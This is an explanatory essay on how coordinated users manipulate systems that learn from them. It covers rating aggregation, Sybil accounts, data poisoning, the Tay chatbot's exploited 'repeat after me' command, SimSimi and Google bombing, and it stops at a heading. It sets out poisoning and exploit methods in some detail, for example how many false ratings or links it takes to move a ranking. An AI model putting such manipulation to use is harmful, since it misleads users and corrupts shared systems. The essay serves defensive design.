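# How Coordinated Users Manipulate Systems That Learn from Them, and How to Prevent It

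## How systems learn from their users and how users can steer them

Many online services change what they show based on what their users do. A search engine reorders its results as people link to pages and click on them. A navigation app updates its traffic map when drivers report a crash, and a chatbot's developer may adjust it using users' ratings of its earlier answers. Operators build services this way because users know things the operators don't, and supply that information almost for free. Learning from users also lets a group of them feed a service false information. In 2016, for instance, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users got it to post abuse.

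Coordinated manipulation is joint action by several people, or by one person with many accounts, to make a system learn something it would not learn from ordinary use. Microsoft pointed out in *Securing the future of AI and machine learning at Microsoft* (2019) that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset if they are free to contribute to it. Christiano wrote in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) that many reputation systems were protected only by a secret algorithm, by staying out of high-stakes uses, or by side information about who the malicious users were.

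### The learning loop

The learning loop has four steps. Users contribute input, and the system combines it, uses the result to update something it stores, and shows users the outcome. Users then contribute again. The stored information that the loop updates is the system's learned state.

A hotel-review site is an ordinary example, and *Aggregating Reputation Feedback* (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009) studied a popular one. A guest returns from New York and gives the hotel an overall rating from 1 to 5. The site stores the arithmetic mean of all the hotel's overall ratings as its new score. If that score has passed a neighbor's, the hotel moves in the city ranking. The next traveler sees the reordered list, probably looks only at the top, books, stays and leaves a rating. Earlier reviews also shape the expectations by which the next guest judges the stay, so a false rating can influence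 the honest ones that follow.

The hotel site keeps two kinds of learned state, counts and rankings. Counts are easier to repair, because an engineer who identifies a false vote can subtract it and recover exactly the total the site would have had without it. Rankings depend on counts but change in jumps, so a tiny change in score can swap two hotels or push one off the first page.

Map data (roads, closures, traffic speeds) describes the physical world, so the operator may be able to check it against independent evidence, meaning information that the manipulators do not control, such as sensor readings. Model weights are the numbers inside a machine-learning model that determine its output. Training spreads the influence of each example over many weights, so the operator cannot remove the effect of a false label by finding and changing one of them. Saved text is text that a system keeps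 and reads back later, such as a chatbot's notes about a user. One passage from one person may be enough to manipulate the system, since there is often no larger body of accurate text to outweigh it.

When the learned state is a model, the attack is usually called data poisoning. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from attacks on a finished model, in which the attacker alters only the input at the moment of use. A poisoned model can keep giving wrong answers to people who have had no contact with the attacker. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft guide for security reviews, gives the example of attackers who submit a legitimate antivirus program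 as malware until the classifier learns to block it on customers' machines. Language models that developers adjust with users' ratings can also be poisoned.

### Which signals count, and from whom

Five design decisions determine how exploitable a feedback loop is: which signals count, who may contribute and with what weight, how the system combines contributions, how soon they take effect, and whether the operator can undo the effect. The questions that Marshall and colleagues want designers to answer before release cover most of these decisions in some form.

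*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) distinguishes feedback that users give explicitly, such as ratings and tags, from feedback that a system infers from browsing, linking or buying. Inferred feedback is plentiful, and most people produce it without trying to influence anything, but a script can also browse to produce false signals. How much a false signal costs matters more than whether it is explicit or inferred. Anyone can post a star rating for free on an open site. If a site accepts ratings only after a paid stay, each false rating costs the price of a room, but the site also rejects ratings from honest guests who booked elsewhere.

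The choice of contributors is harder, because a system can distinguish accounts but not the people behind them. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts or devices that appear independent but share one operator. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about peer-to-peer networks. These networks rely on redundancy, querying several machines in case one is hostile, but this protection fails if one party controls all of them. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

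Simple substitutes for such an authority become less effective over time. A site might trust only accounts above a certain age, for example, but Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mass-produced and mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which the company believes somebody was keeping to use later, once they had aged.

Identity checks don't stop brigading, in which a group from one community arrives together to vote or comment in another, because each brigader may be a real person with one account. IFTAS's *Brigading*, a definition for moderators of decentralized social networks, also includes coordinated voting, mass reporting and floods of reviews, while Meta's *Security threats* uses the term only for coordinated harassment and lists mass reporting separately. A designer who borrows a rule against brigading from another platform should check which of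 these behaviors it covers.

A system can let anyone contribute but make contributors earn their influence. In Resnick and Sami's scheme, the recommender records how far each rating moved its prediction for a given user. Once that user has rated the item, the recommender also records whether the move made the prediction better or worse. A rater's total harm can never exceed the good that rater has already done plus a small allowance. To limit the total damage from *n* fake accounts to *c*, the designer gives each account an allowance of *c*/*n*. The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect, not its influence on later predictions.

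Honest newcomers also begin with almost no influence, and the scheme discards information from each of them in an amount that grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Resnick and Sami proved that any scheme with the same guarantee must discard about as much in the worst case, because a well-informed newcomer and a random guesser look alike until many ratings have come in. If attackers could create unlimited fake accounts, a recommender would have to discard all the information from genuine raters.

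### How the system combines contributions

Suppose a hotel has 200 honest ratings: 60 fives, 90 fours, 40 threes and 10 twos. They add up to 800, so the mean is 4.0. The median, the middle rating when all are in order, is 4. A competitor now adds false one-star ratings.

| False ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 50 | 3.40 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.5 |
| 101 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 201 | 2.50 | 1 |

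Each false rating lowers the mean a little, and fifty of them lower it by 0.6 of a star. The median does not change until the hundredth false rating, when the two middle ratings are 3 and 4, so the median, by the usual convention, is 3.5. With 101 false ratings, it falls to 3. The median depends only on how many ratings lie on each side of it, so a one-star rating lowers it no more than a three-star one does. The median is an example of robust aggregation, which combines many contributions so that a minority of false ones changes the result only a little.

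Statisticians measure a statistic's resistance to false values by its breakdown point, the share of false values needed to move the result by any amount an attacker chooses. The breakdown point is one half for the median and effectively zero for the mean, since a single extreme value can move the mean any distance. A rating scale from 1 to 5 limits how far each false rating can move it. Garcin and colleagues calculated that lowering the mean of a hotel with 100 ratings from 4.5 to 4 would take 17 one-star ratings.

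They then tried the attack on real data, adding five-star ratings to hotels in four cities until each hotel's rank changed. On average, this took about five false ratings when the site ranked by the mean and about 20 when it ranked by the median. It took only two with a weighted mean that favored recent ratings, so keeping a score current this way can make it easier to manipulate. The number needed also depended on how many honest ratings a hotel had. Under the median, it took about 41 false ratings in Las Vegas, where hotels had roughly 280 reviews each, but fewer than four in Sydney, where they had about 36.

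A high breakdown point does not guarantee that a few false ratings will have little effect, either. When honest opinion is almost evenly split between two ratings, a few false ones can move the median more than the mean. If a hotel's 200 honest ratings are 101 fours and 99 threes, three false one-star ratings lower its median from 4 to 3 but its mean only from 3.51 to 3.47.

The median also removes a reason to exaggerate. If five ratings average 4 and the next guest thinks the hotel deserves a 3, an honest 3 lowers the mean to 3.83, while a dishonest 1 lowers it to 3.5, closer to what the guest wants. With the median, a guest who thinks the hotel is overrated gains nothing by rating it lower than their honest opinion, because their honest rating is already below the median. This holds for one person with one rating, but someone with twenty accounts can still move the median by using all of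 them.

The median can also hide the complaints of a sincere minority. If fifty guests in wheelchairs had found the elevator broken and left one star each, the mean would have dropped to 3.4 and the median would have stayed at 4, as it did with the competitor's fifty. A hotel with 101 fours and 99 ones has a median of 4, though almost half its guests had a miserable stay. A designer can partly address this by showing the full spread of ratings beside the score, but the complaints still won't affect a ranking based on the median alone. Garcin and colleagues favor the median or the mode (the most common rating) for helping people choose, but concede that a site meant to pressure hotels to maintain good service may want raters to be able to move the ranking easily.

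### When input takes effect, and how to undo it

In online learning, a system updates continuously from live input, which takes effect without review. In batch retraining, the operator collects input over a period, filters it, trains a new version and tests it before release. Other sources use these terms somewhat differently. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, calls training "dynamic" or "online" if developers retrain the model continuously or frequently, so readers can't tell from the label whether anyone checks the data first.

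According to Google's *Dynamic (Online) Training*, training offline leaves ample time to verify a model before it goes into production, at the risk that the model grows stale. How much staleness is tolerable depends on the subject. A hotel's score can wait a week, but a report of a traffic jam is worthless if it has to wait for a nightly review. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody examines the incoming data. Microsoft warned that malicious data a system initially treats as low-confidence becomes trusted over time if it is correctly formatted and there is enough of it.

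When filters fail, the operator can roll the system back to an earlier version of what it learned. This requires that the operator kept that version and can tell when the bad input began. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, quarantine the hostile part and retrain. Rollback also deletes every honest rating made since the restored version. If the operator has a log of who contributed what, it can instead recompute the scores without the suspect accounts, but the log contains personal data that must be protected. Neither method helps a traveler who has already booked because of a false score.

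### Telling manipulation from sincere collective action

The fifty guests with the broken elevator and the competitor with fifty accounts gave the hotel site the same numbers. Any system that learns from its users has this problem, because a sincere campaign and a dishonest one can produce identical data. According to Microsoft, machine-learning models are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from harmless but unusual data.

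Some researchers regard coordinated steering as a legitimate tool. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) defines algorithmic collective action as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model's behavior, and presents it as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to work on "data leverage", in which users put pressure on a platform by withholding their data (a data strike) or altering it together. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines music listeners who agree on changes to their own playlists to influence a recommender. One altered playlist has little effect, but with enough participants the recommendations shift, while those for other users stay largely the same. The work contrasts this authentic use of a service with data poisoning,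 which is often artificial and sometimes malicious. The contrast is fair, but the recommender can't directly observe whether use is authentic, because it receives only the playlists.

Designers therefore cannot determine from data alone what counts as manipulation, and they need a rule. Meta bases its rule on deception about identity. The company removes networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, whatever they post, so it doesn't have to judge whether a post is true. The rule is also useful when content doesn't reveal the manipulation, since dormant accounts post nothing and engagement bait looks like any other post. It does not cover real people who campaign under their own names.

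Valve, which runs the game store Steam, uses relevance to decide whether to count sudden floods of reviews meant to lower a game's score. According to its 2019 statement, which Shacknews reproduced in *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, Valve discounts a flood if its subject has no bearing on whether future buyers will be happy with the game. Software flags unusual activity without trying to explain it, and staff then investigate. Valve admitted to a gray area, but it applies the rule broadly. PC Gamer reported in *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* that complaints about copy protection or license terms count as off-topic, and that once staff have marked a period, the score excludes all reviews from it, including those that discuss only the game.

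The two rules can give different results for the hotel. Fifty guests who post under their own names about a broken elevator pass both. Fifty fake accounts that post the same complaint break Meta's rule but pass Valve's test of relevance, unless somebody checks whether the elevator is actually broken. Fifty real customers who post objections to the owner's politics pass Meta's rule but fail Valve's.

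## What went wrong with Microsoft's Tay

The surviving evidence suggests that most of the worst tweets from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users exploiting a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. People who warn about systems that learn from their users usually cite Tay, and they commonly say that users taught it to be racist in less than a day. Nobody outside Microsoft can say for certain whether Tay also learned from the abuse. The answer matters to designers because removing a careless command does not protect a learning process from manipulation.

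### The sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company's research and Bing teams had designed the bot to talk like a 19-year-old American and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymized public data and that the bot would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft wrote on its website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

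A thread about Tay opened at 11 a.m. on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking outsiders, and drew 315 replies. The time comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who reconstructed the day's events on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, puts the first post at about 2 p.m. Eastern, which matches if Thomas used Pacific time. According to Thomas, 4chan users baited Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours and showed no sign of knowing how it worked.

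At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command. If someone told Tay to "repeat after me," it would post the next thing that person wrote. Five minutes later, an anonymous user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example to prove that they worked. BuzzFeed News reported in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum, and that more people joined in once they saw that Tay would post nearly anything.

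The users coordinated only slightly. One person with one account could make Tay post a slogan, so they did not need Sybil accounts or a majority of the input. The crowd increased the number of these posts and publicized them by sharing screenshots of Tay's replies, often without the commands that had produced them.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. By then the bot had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, or about 100 a minute. The company gave two explanations on March 24. In a statement printed by Fortune, it said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson told eWeek, for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills." Unlike the first explanation, the second could also apply to a bot that did not learn from users.

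Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized on March 25 in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, which he never named, and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack." He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Tay came back online five days later, on March 30, and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, apparently a stock reply to users who write too often. Fortune reported that the messages swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and explained that it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing. This second failure happened because the system being tested could still reach the public account, and no attacker was involved. Microsoft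 never relaunched Tay, and released a successor, Zo, that December.

### Where an offensive tweet could come from

Tay could have produced an offensive tweet in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence: repeating a user's words on command, drawing on text it had at launch, or learning from that day's conversations.

Repetition is the easiest to recognize because anyone who opens the thread can see the command just above the tweet. The program copies the user's words into its reply without having to store them.

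Text from before the launch is harder to trace. Tay might have retrieved an old reply whole or joined pieces of several. It could have posted such a tweet even if no troll had ever written to it, and a search of older posts might turn up the original. Smerity, a machine learning blogger, argued in *TayAndYou* that many of the worst tweets came from this older text, and that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet."

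Tay's failure was data poisoning only if users' messages changed what Tay had learned, and abusive phrases then appeared in replies to people who had not typed them. But Microsoft advertised Tay as personalized, and a personalized bot might store what it learns from each user separately. A troll would then make Tay ruder only to that troll.

Reporters and bloggers documented a few tweets well enough to sort them, at least provisionally. The account of the Gervais reply comes from a Verge article preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

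| Tweet | What came just before it | Likely origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Semitic remark | A refusal to comment, then the repeat command | Repetition | BuzzFeed News |
| Caption on a photo of Hitler | A user sent the photo | Caption from before launch | BuzzFeed News |
| Claim that the comedian Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism" | The question whether Gervais was an atheist | Recombined older text, though learning is possible | AI Incident Database |
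| Reply that the Holocaust "was made up" | The question whether it happened | Older text or learning | Know Your Meme |
| Claim that George W. Bush "did 9/11," with praise for Hitler | Unclear from the quotation | Unknown | Fortune |

The anti-Semitic remark is the most informative of these. A user first tried to elicit it in conversation, but Tay answered that it didn't comment on such issues. The same user then got the remark with the repeat command, which was not subject to whatever had restrained Tay in conversation. If Tay had absorbed anti-Semitism from its users, it probably would not have deflected the subject a moment earlier.

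In the photo game, Tay circled a face in a picture and posted a message over it. According to Smerity, it had only a few messages to choose from. When users sent it pictures of Hitler, it added a phrase that would have been harmless on a selfie.

Thomas examined the Gervais reply because no repeat command came before it. He thought it was typical of sentences that programs generate from a large body of text. Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, then attached them to the wrong person. He suggested that if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered in the same pattern, that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. His explanation is plausible, but users had been sending Tay messages about Hitler all day, so the reply alone can't rule out that Tay had learned from them.

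The origin of Tay's Holocaust reply, "It was made up," is even less clear. The same words would fit thousands of harmless questions about whether something happened. A program that matches questions to stock answers could have picked them with no hostile input, but they could just as well have come from a troll.

### The dispute over whether Tay learned

Most commentators assumed that Tay had learned. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, wrote that Tay at first repeated what trolls wrote and soon "learned" to say such things without goading. Even the fact-checking site Snopes (2016) wrote that the bot had proved beyond doubt that it could learn something. But some noticed the command at once. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) called it poorly conceived programming, though only part of the problem.

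The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer went furthest in blaming dictation rather than learning. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he reported that he had analyzed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause of the objectionable ones. He called the "repeat after me" command a backdoor and urged readers to demand the whole thread when somebody cited a tweet as evidence of learning. The advice is sound, but his count is hard to check because he published only a small sample, which he described as non-random.

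Thomas started from the same evidence and publicly changed his mind. He first wrote that the command had poisoned Tay because the dictated text had entered its language system, where continuous learning reinforced it the more trolls used it. He withdrew this later the same day because, after some searching, he had found no sign that Tay reused the inserted text. It appeared to repeat the words only when a user gave the command. Within two hours he had also added evidence against his own explanation. Business Insider had reported that "some — but not all" of the offensive tweets came from repetition, and Thomas found the Gervais thread, in which no command appeared. He warned that many of the images in the press came from trolls, so nobody could be sure what had preceded them.

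The timing supports the correction. Users abused Tay for several hours before they discovered the command. If Tay learned fast enough to explain that day's tweets, this abuse should have changed it noticeably, but Thomas saw no such effect. If Tay learned only overnight, the abuse would have had no effect by the afternoon, but learning couldn't explain the afternoon's tweets either. Thomas had no access to Tay's code or records, and Microsoft had deleted many of the worst tweets, so he may have missed a case of reuse.

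In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas tried to explain where the command came from. After a reader pointed out that chatbots of the late 1990s had similar commands, Thomas searched a published copy of the rules for ALICE, an open-source chatbot, and found entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this." He inferred that Microsoft had built Tay's scripted behavior on ALICE or something like it and had forgotten to remove the rule. Ottenheimer took this as scientific proof, but only "repeat this" made ALICE echo the user. In the copy Thomas found, the rule for "repeat after me" made ALICE tell the user to stop playing word games, and the version he tried online answered with three dots. The find shows that such commands were common, but not how Tay got one.

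Fortune compared Tay to the older chatbot SmarterChild and suggested that Tay's makers had meant it to repeat people's statements to engage them. BuzzFeed News described the command as a game. If either account is right, Microsoft's engineers knew about the command and misjudged it, whereas Thomas believed that they had overlooked it.

Smerity doubted that Tay had done any online learning. He argued that the answers that drew the most attention, witty or offensive, were mostly near-exact repeats of older text, and he showed one that duplicated a reply from a month before. That example was witty, so it shows that Tay reused old text but not that its worst tweets were reused.

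The most official account treats Tay as a case of poisoning. *ATLAS* (2020), MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes the incident in four steps. Users could reach Tay through Twitter messages. Tay used those interactions as training data. Attackers, whom MITRE identifies as 4chan users, then skewed the data with the repeat command. As a result, Tay began to produce abusive language unprompted in conversations with "innocent users." MITRE classifies the skewing of the data under the technique "Poison Training Data."

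For MITRE's account to hold, a phrase that one user dictated to Tay must have appeared later in an unprompted tweet to another user. Thomas looked for such a case and couldn't find one, and MITRE's entry gives no example. The entry lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident and cites Lee's apology, but the apology does not say what the vulnerability was. It also cites a 2019 article from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, which the AI Incident Database also holds. That article had already stated that Tay "internalized" the trolls' language, and MITRE's entry refers to Tay's "internalization" of it. MITRE may therefore have taken the claim from the article, in which case the two are not independent evidence.

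The label also fits awkwardly because Tay's users got their results within seconds, in public. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which defines the technique, describes an attacker who corrupts a dataset to plant a weakness that is hard to detect and takes effect later.

Poisoning is still a plausible idea. Thomas quoted a developer on the forum Hacker News whose chatbot had turned casually racist a day or two after activation. The developer read the logs, traced the language to one especially vitriolic person, and left the bot running. Months later it was much better but still lapsed occasionally. The logs make this a convincing, documented case of learning. For Tay, the repeat command accounts for the best-documented abuse, and text from before the launch explains the Gervais reply at least as well as learning does.

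### Which design choices failed

The repeat command was a mistake on any reading, because it let strangers write text that appeared under the name of Microsoft's bot, and nothing checked that text before it was posted. Removing the command would have meant losing only one of Tay's games. Checking every finished tweet would have prevented more abuse, because it would also have covered captions, old text and anything Tay had learned. Smerity thought that even a swearing filter would have flagged most of the worst cases, though he conceded that the bot would still have posted something insulting.

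Reports differ on what filters Tay had. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) wrote that chatbots usually have a list of words they won't repeat, such as "Hitler" or "genocide," and that Tay apparently had none. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Both may be right, since a vulgarity filter would miss a neo-Nazi slogan with no swear words. Microsoft had also prepared safe answers on a few subjects, including Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, and Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games. Prepared answers only work for controversies that developers anticipate. A general filter covers more but also blocks more harmless conversation. For example, a bot that can't mention Hitler can't answer a question about his role in the Second World War or agree with a user who condemns him.

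The public account made each failure worse. Anyone could address Tay, and anyone on Twitter could read its replies. If the command had worked only in private chats, a user who dictated an insult would have been the only person to see it, unless someone shared a screenshot. If Tay did learn from users, the open account also let hostile strangers contribute to its training on the same terms as everyone else. Restricting Tay to invited users would have reduced both risks, but Microsoft had chosen Twitter to reach a large number of people.

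In his apology, Lee described extensive filtering, user studies and stress tests, but Microsoft's tests aimed to make talking to Tay a positive experience, not to find out how it could be abused. Eric Horvitz, then a managing director of Microsoft's research arm, admitted in an interview that Fortune China carried in 2018, "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world." Thomas thought the fault lay in ordinary quality control, and that someone should have gone through Tay's scripted rules before release and asked which ones should be available to the public. That review would have cost less than hiring people to attack the bot, and it would probably have caught the command. It would not have caught the Gervais reply, because no single rule produced it.

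No human approved Tay's tweets before they went out. An Inverse article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, contrasted this with Facebook's assistant M, which combined software with human staff. Microsoft would have needed about 17 people reading without a break to check every tweet, at 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet. It could have slowed the bot down or held back only the tweets that a filter flagged as doubtful. Instead, staff deleted tweets after the public had seen them and users had taken screenshots.

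If Tay's worst tweets came from text it had before the launch, Microsoft's main failure was not cleaning that text and not testing the bot privately with thousands of provocative questions. Filtering out crude posts, however, would also have removed much of the slang that Tay was supposed to imitate. Faults that come from training text are easier to find than faults learned from users, because engineers can test a version that isn't changing as often as they like.

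If Tay learned as it went, Microsoft's mistake was to let conversations change the bot without reviewing them first. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made an AI assistant, gave Inverse a reason for this design, saying that a bot with a static store of text would have had trouble discussing the weather or current events. Retraining Tay in batches would have given Microsoft time to remove the abuse, but Tay would not have known the day's news. Microsoft could have partly solved this with a news feed that trolls did not control.

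### XiaoIce and SimSimi

Microsoft had reason to be optimistic about Tay. Its chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014 and, according to Lee's apology, had about 40 million users. Fortune reported on the day Tay launched that XiaoIce had 15 million users on the social network Weibo alone. The New York Times, quoted in a comparison by Santa Clara University, described people turning to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like the attack on Tay.

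XiaoIce's record was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Forty million people who want company test whether a bot is pleasant, but they may never try what a few hundred hostile users will try in an afternoon. XiaoIce might also have had better safeguards, no repeat command, or users less interested in embarrassing Microsoft. Chinese platforms censor political speech, which removes some of the material that trolls would use. The published comparisons don't separate these causes, so a designer can't tell from the two bots whether learning from conversation is safe or dangerous.

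Users certainly taught SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot that dates from 2002. According to The Next Web (2016), the program searches a database of responses for each sentence a user types and returns one at random. Users teach it by filling in a form with a new sentence and the answer it should give; it does not learn automatically. Other users may then receive that answer. The learned state in the learning loop is saved text, and one contribution is enough to change it.

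Thai users taught SimSimi to swear, and in early February 2012 the country's Culture Ministry complained (Saiyasombut, 2012, *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms*). PRI (2012) reported that the developer had agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them. When a system stores what it learns as text, an engineer can easily search the database and delete the matching entries. But SimSimi also made offensive remarks about politicians when users typed their names, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*, and a list of curse words would miss insults made of ordinary words.

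IBTimes UK, in *What is SimSimi?*, wrote that Thailand had reportedly banned the app that year. But according to Fierce Network's *Who is responsible for the actions of a self-learning artificial intelligence (AI)?*, the developers withdrew it under pressure by making it answer every Thai sentence with "I have no response." This removed everything Thai users had taught SimSimi, harmless or not, but it still responded with insults to questions in English about the Thai prime minister.

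The common story about Tay describes SimSimi's failure better than Tay's own. Users openly taught SimSimi abusive answers, which it stored and gave to other people. IBTimes UK later reported complaints that the app enabled bullying, since a child could teach it an insult about a classmate for others to find. The app filtered bad words by then, but a cruel sentence about a named child may not contain any.

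### What would settle the question

Microsoft has, or once had, the evidence needed to determine whether Tay learned. Its server logs should record each incoming message, the reply and, ideally, which part of the program wrote the reply (the repeat command, a prepared answer, retrieval from stored text or a language model). Copies of Tay's learned state from launch and from shutdown would be even better evidence, because identical copies would mean that Tay did not learn that day.

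If the launch and shutdown copies differ, engineers could ask both the Gervais and Holocaust questions repeatedly, in case the replies are partly random. If the launch copy gave the offensive answers just as often, the day's messages were not needed to produce them. If only the shutdown copy gave them, that would be the first solid example to support the claim that users' messages poisoned Tay. The engineers would have to exclude any memory Tay had of the particular user asking the question, or test its effect separately. Otherwise, they might mistake Tay's adaptation to one troll for a change that affected everyone.

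Microsoft has published neither the logs nor the copies. A month after the incident, Leith (2016) argued in *Leith on life* that the company should put Tay back online, partly because its 96,000 tweets were valuable as a record. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay and described it as a search engine rather than AI. That would support the idea that Tay retrieved stored text, but nobody has verified the claim.

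Twitter, now X, may still have the deleted tweets and their threads. With access to them, an outside researcher could run a narrower test by collecting the phrases that users dictated after 4:50 p.m. and searching for them in Tay's later replies to people who never gave the command. If a distinctive phrase was absent from Tay's original text but later appeared in replies to several unconnected users, that would be strong evidence of shared learning. Finding no such phrase would be evidence against shared learning, provided that the archive was complete.

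## Choosing which signals a search engine learns from

A search engine has to rank pages whose owners want to be first. The words on a page are a weak signal because the owner can write anything there. Google's founders, Brin and Page, complained in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that people abused any text that visitors couldn't see, and that many companies already specialized in manipulating search engines. They decided to rely heavily on links, since a site's owner has less control over what other sites publish. This made results for common searches hard to manipulate, but pranksters soon found that results for rare phrases were still very easy to manipulate.

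### Links as votes

PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to. A vote from an important page counts for more, and a page with many outgoing links divides its influence among them. Brin and Page gave this formula:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T1) is the number of links on page T1, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each score depends on others, so a program recalculates them all until they stop changing. Brin and Page imagined a surfer who keeps clicking links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. The more often the surfer would land on a page, the higher its PageRank. Brin and Page wrote that all the scores add up to 1, but with the formula as printed they average 1 if every page links somewhere.

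PageRank doesn't measure what a page is about, so Google also used anchor text, the clickable words of a link, and credited them to the page the link points to. Brin and Page argued that other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. Anchor text also let Google find images and pages it had never downloaded, such as the White House home page, which was the top result in their sample search for "bill clinton."

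Suppose 40 bloggers play a joke on a hotel by linking to its home page with the words "soggy waffle palace." The phrase appears nowhere on the hotel's site. A food writer's essay uses the phrase 12 times, and two other pages link to the essay with the words "this essay." Each linking page has a PageRank of 1 and contains 20 links, so each link adds 0.85 × 1/20, or 0.0425, to its target's PageRank.

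Google also scored how well a page's words matched the search. It gave each kind of match its own weight and counted repetitions only up to a point. Brin and Page didn't publish the weights, so the table assumes 1 for a phrase in the body of a page, 5 for a phrase in anchor text, and no credit beyond ten repetitions. The table leaves out any other links to the hotel.

| | Essay | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
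| Phrase in the page's own text | 12 | 0 |
| Links that use the phrase | 0 | 40 |
| Text score | 10 | 50 |
| PageRank | 0.24 | 1.85 |

The hotel scores higher on both measures than the only page that is really about the phrase. Brin and Page limited the credit for repetition so that no single factor could have too much influence, but the limit doesn't help here because the hotel would win with only three links, far below the limit. Those links would give it a text score of 15 and a PageRank of 0.28.

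The same bloggers would fail with "New York hotels." An established travel site would also have the full text score for that phrase, and its PageRank might be 500. Matching it would take nearly 12,000 links from ordinary blogs, or 12 from pages with a PageRank of 1,000. How hard this signal is to fake therefore depends on how much honest input the false links have to outweigh.

### From "talentless hack" to "miserable failure"

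*Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005) reports that a Google search for "more evil than Satan" returned Microsoft's home page in 1999. In 2001, the columnist Adam Mathes worked out why such results appeared and named the technique Google bombing. On April 6 of that year, he asked his readers to link to his friend Andy Pressman's site with the words "talentless hack" (Byrne, 2004). Many of them had blogs, and within days Pressman's site was the first result for the phrase, where it stayed for at least eleven months. Mathes noted that the links had to be spread across the web, because repeating one on a single page would have no effect.

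The best-known Google bomb began in September 2003, when the Democratic presidential candidate Dick Gephardt called George W. Bush a "miserable failure." The blogger George Johnston soon urged others to link those words to Bush's official biography, and by December the biography was Google's top result for the phrase, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Kills Bush's Miserable Failure Search & Other Google Bombs*. Bush's supporters retaliated with links to Jimmy Carter, Hillary Clinton and the filmmaker Michael Moore.

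Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, estimated that the bomb had needed a few hundred links at most. Tatum's 2005 count is roughly consistent with that. He found 2,690 links to the biography from about 1,000 domains, of which 43 percent were government sites and another 43 percent were blogs or personal pages, most of them run by bombers. Some of these bombers were targeting other phrases, such as "worst president ever." The government links probably helped the bombers by giving the biography a high PageRank, so that the bombers had to supply only the words.

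Google at first saw no harm in this. Its technology director, Craig Silverstein, told the New York Times that the prank hadn't displaced any legitimate site in results for "miserable failure," and that Google merely reflected opinion on the web. Sullivan answered that Gephardt's own campaign site, where readers could learn what the phrase meant, had dropped from third place to eighth in two weeks. He also objected that a few hundred people don't speak for millions of web users. In November 2005, Sullivan found that "failure" was bringing the White House site more visitors than any other search term.

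### Google's fix of January 2007

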